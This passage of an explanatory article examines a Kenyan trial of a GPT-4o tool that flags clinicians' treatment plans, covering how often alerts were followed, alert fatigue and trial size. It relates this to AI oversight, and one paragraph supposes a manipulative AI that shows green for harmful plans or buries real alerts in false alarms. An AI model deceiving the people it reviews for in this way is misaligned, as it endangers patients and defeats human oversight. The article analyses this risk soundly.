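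Academic doctors who saw only the written records of 59 of the patients found errors 16 percentage points less often in the revised plans than in the originals. The physicians who had met these patients saw a drop of only 4 points, which could be chance. The academics had more training and may have been right about long-term risks such as high blood pressure. But the disagreement is a good reason not to treat better-rated records as proof of better care.

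The health workers followed about a third of the AI's recommendations. They were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's, although they said the AI had helped them give better care in 95% of visits. So drafting a plan first doesn't necessarily make someone a good judge of the AI's criticism of it.

The AI was also limited by what the health workers wrote down, which left out any symptoms they hadn't noticed. Giving it the physician's description of the symptoms improved its comments, but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. This limitation is the informed oversight problem with the roles reversed, since the AI has to judge a plan from an account written by the plan's author.

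### A thousand red alerts

In the Kenyan trial, experts also reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised a red alert. They rated 49.4% of the advice as definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% as mostly so, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4%.

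The experts considered 716 responses unjustified, but clinicians rejected the advice completely in only 232 cases, so in at least 484 of the unjustified responses the clinician followed some or all of it. For example, a clinician might order the test that the AI suggested but keep the antibiotic that it advised against.

The experts may have been too harsh. They worked from records, and a clinician may know that the patient can't afford a test or the pharmacy has run out of a drug. In the survey by Korom and colleagues, one clinician complained that the tool showed red for injections even when the notes said the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer who uses the tool, told NPR that its recommendations are seldom wrong but help only about half the time. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, so some sound advice may not be worth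 the time it takes.

Even so, good local reasons probably don't explain most of the 716 cases. The experts, who judged most of the advice to be sound, were Kenyan family doctors with at least ten years' experience.

### Getting clinicians to act on an objection

At first, the alerts in the new version had almost no effect. As a baseline, Penda also ran the tool for clinicians who couldn't see its alerts. In both groups, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved. Some clinicians in the group with visible alerts may not have seen them, because the early software was slow and unreliable. In one case, an infant with a fever and low oxygen died after the AI raised several red alerts recommending oxygen and a further check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

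Penda then fixed the software, coached clinicians and showed them how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% for clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% for the others. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% in the first month to 13% afterwards. People can therefore learn to pay attention to an AI's objections, but here it took continuing work by managers. By the end of the study, the clinicians who had left the most alerts unresolved were starting to leave more unresolved again.

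The number of alerts also matters, much as it does in approval fatigue. Early tests produced so many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history that Penda relaxed the standard. This made the alerts easier to take seriously, but the AI then flagged fewer of the gaps it found.

Inattention does less harm here than with coding agents, because a patient whose clinician ignores a sound objection gets the plan they would have got without the AI. Inattention can therefore remove most of the benefit of a design in which humans propose the actions, without adding much new risk.

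That holds only if clinicians still do their own checks when they see a green tick, and the tick doesn't reliably mean there are no errors. In the 2025 study, doctors found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the AI's last check of the diagnosis was green. For treatment, the figure was 33.6%.

Pressure to resolve alerts could also shift decisions from the clinician to the AI. The AI checks the record again after each change, so a clinician who wants to avoid a red alert may keep revising the record until the alert clears. Penda's clinicians are free to leave an alert red, which limits this risk, but the company also compares them on how often they do.

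### Comparisons nobody has made

The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. That would be a remarkable result for a tool that comments on notes. By the same method, detecting a 23% reduction would take roughly 50,000 patients. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference.

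The trial also provides little evidence about manipulation, because there is no sign that GPT-4o was trying to mislead the clinicians. An AI that was trying to could show green for a harmful plan, and a review of red alerts would never find it. It could also raise so many false alarms that clinicians stopped reading the real ones.

The trial also didn't include a group in which the AI proposed a plan first. The old version had an option that wrote a treatment plan on request, which accounted for 23% of its use, but Obong'o and colleagues didn't measure its effect on patients. Clinicians might have followed more of the advice, both sound and unsafe, if it had come as a finished plan.

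Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher who wasn't involved in the trial, told NPR that AI could eventually draft the notes for health workers to edit, so that they could see more patients. The clinician would then review what the AI proposes, with even less time for each patient.
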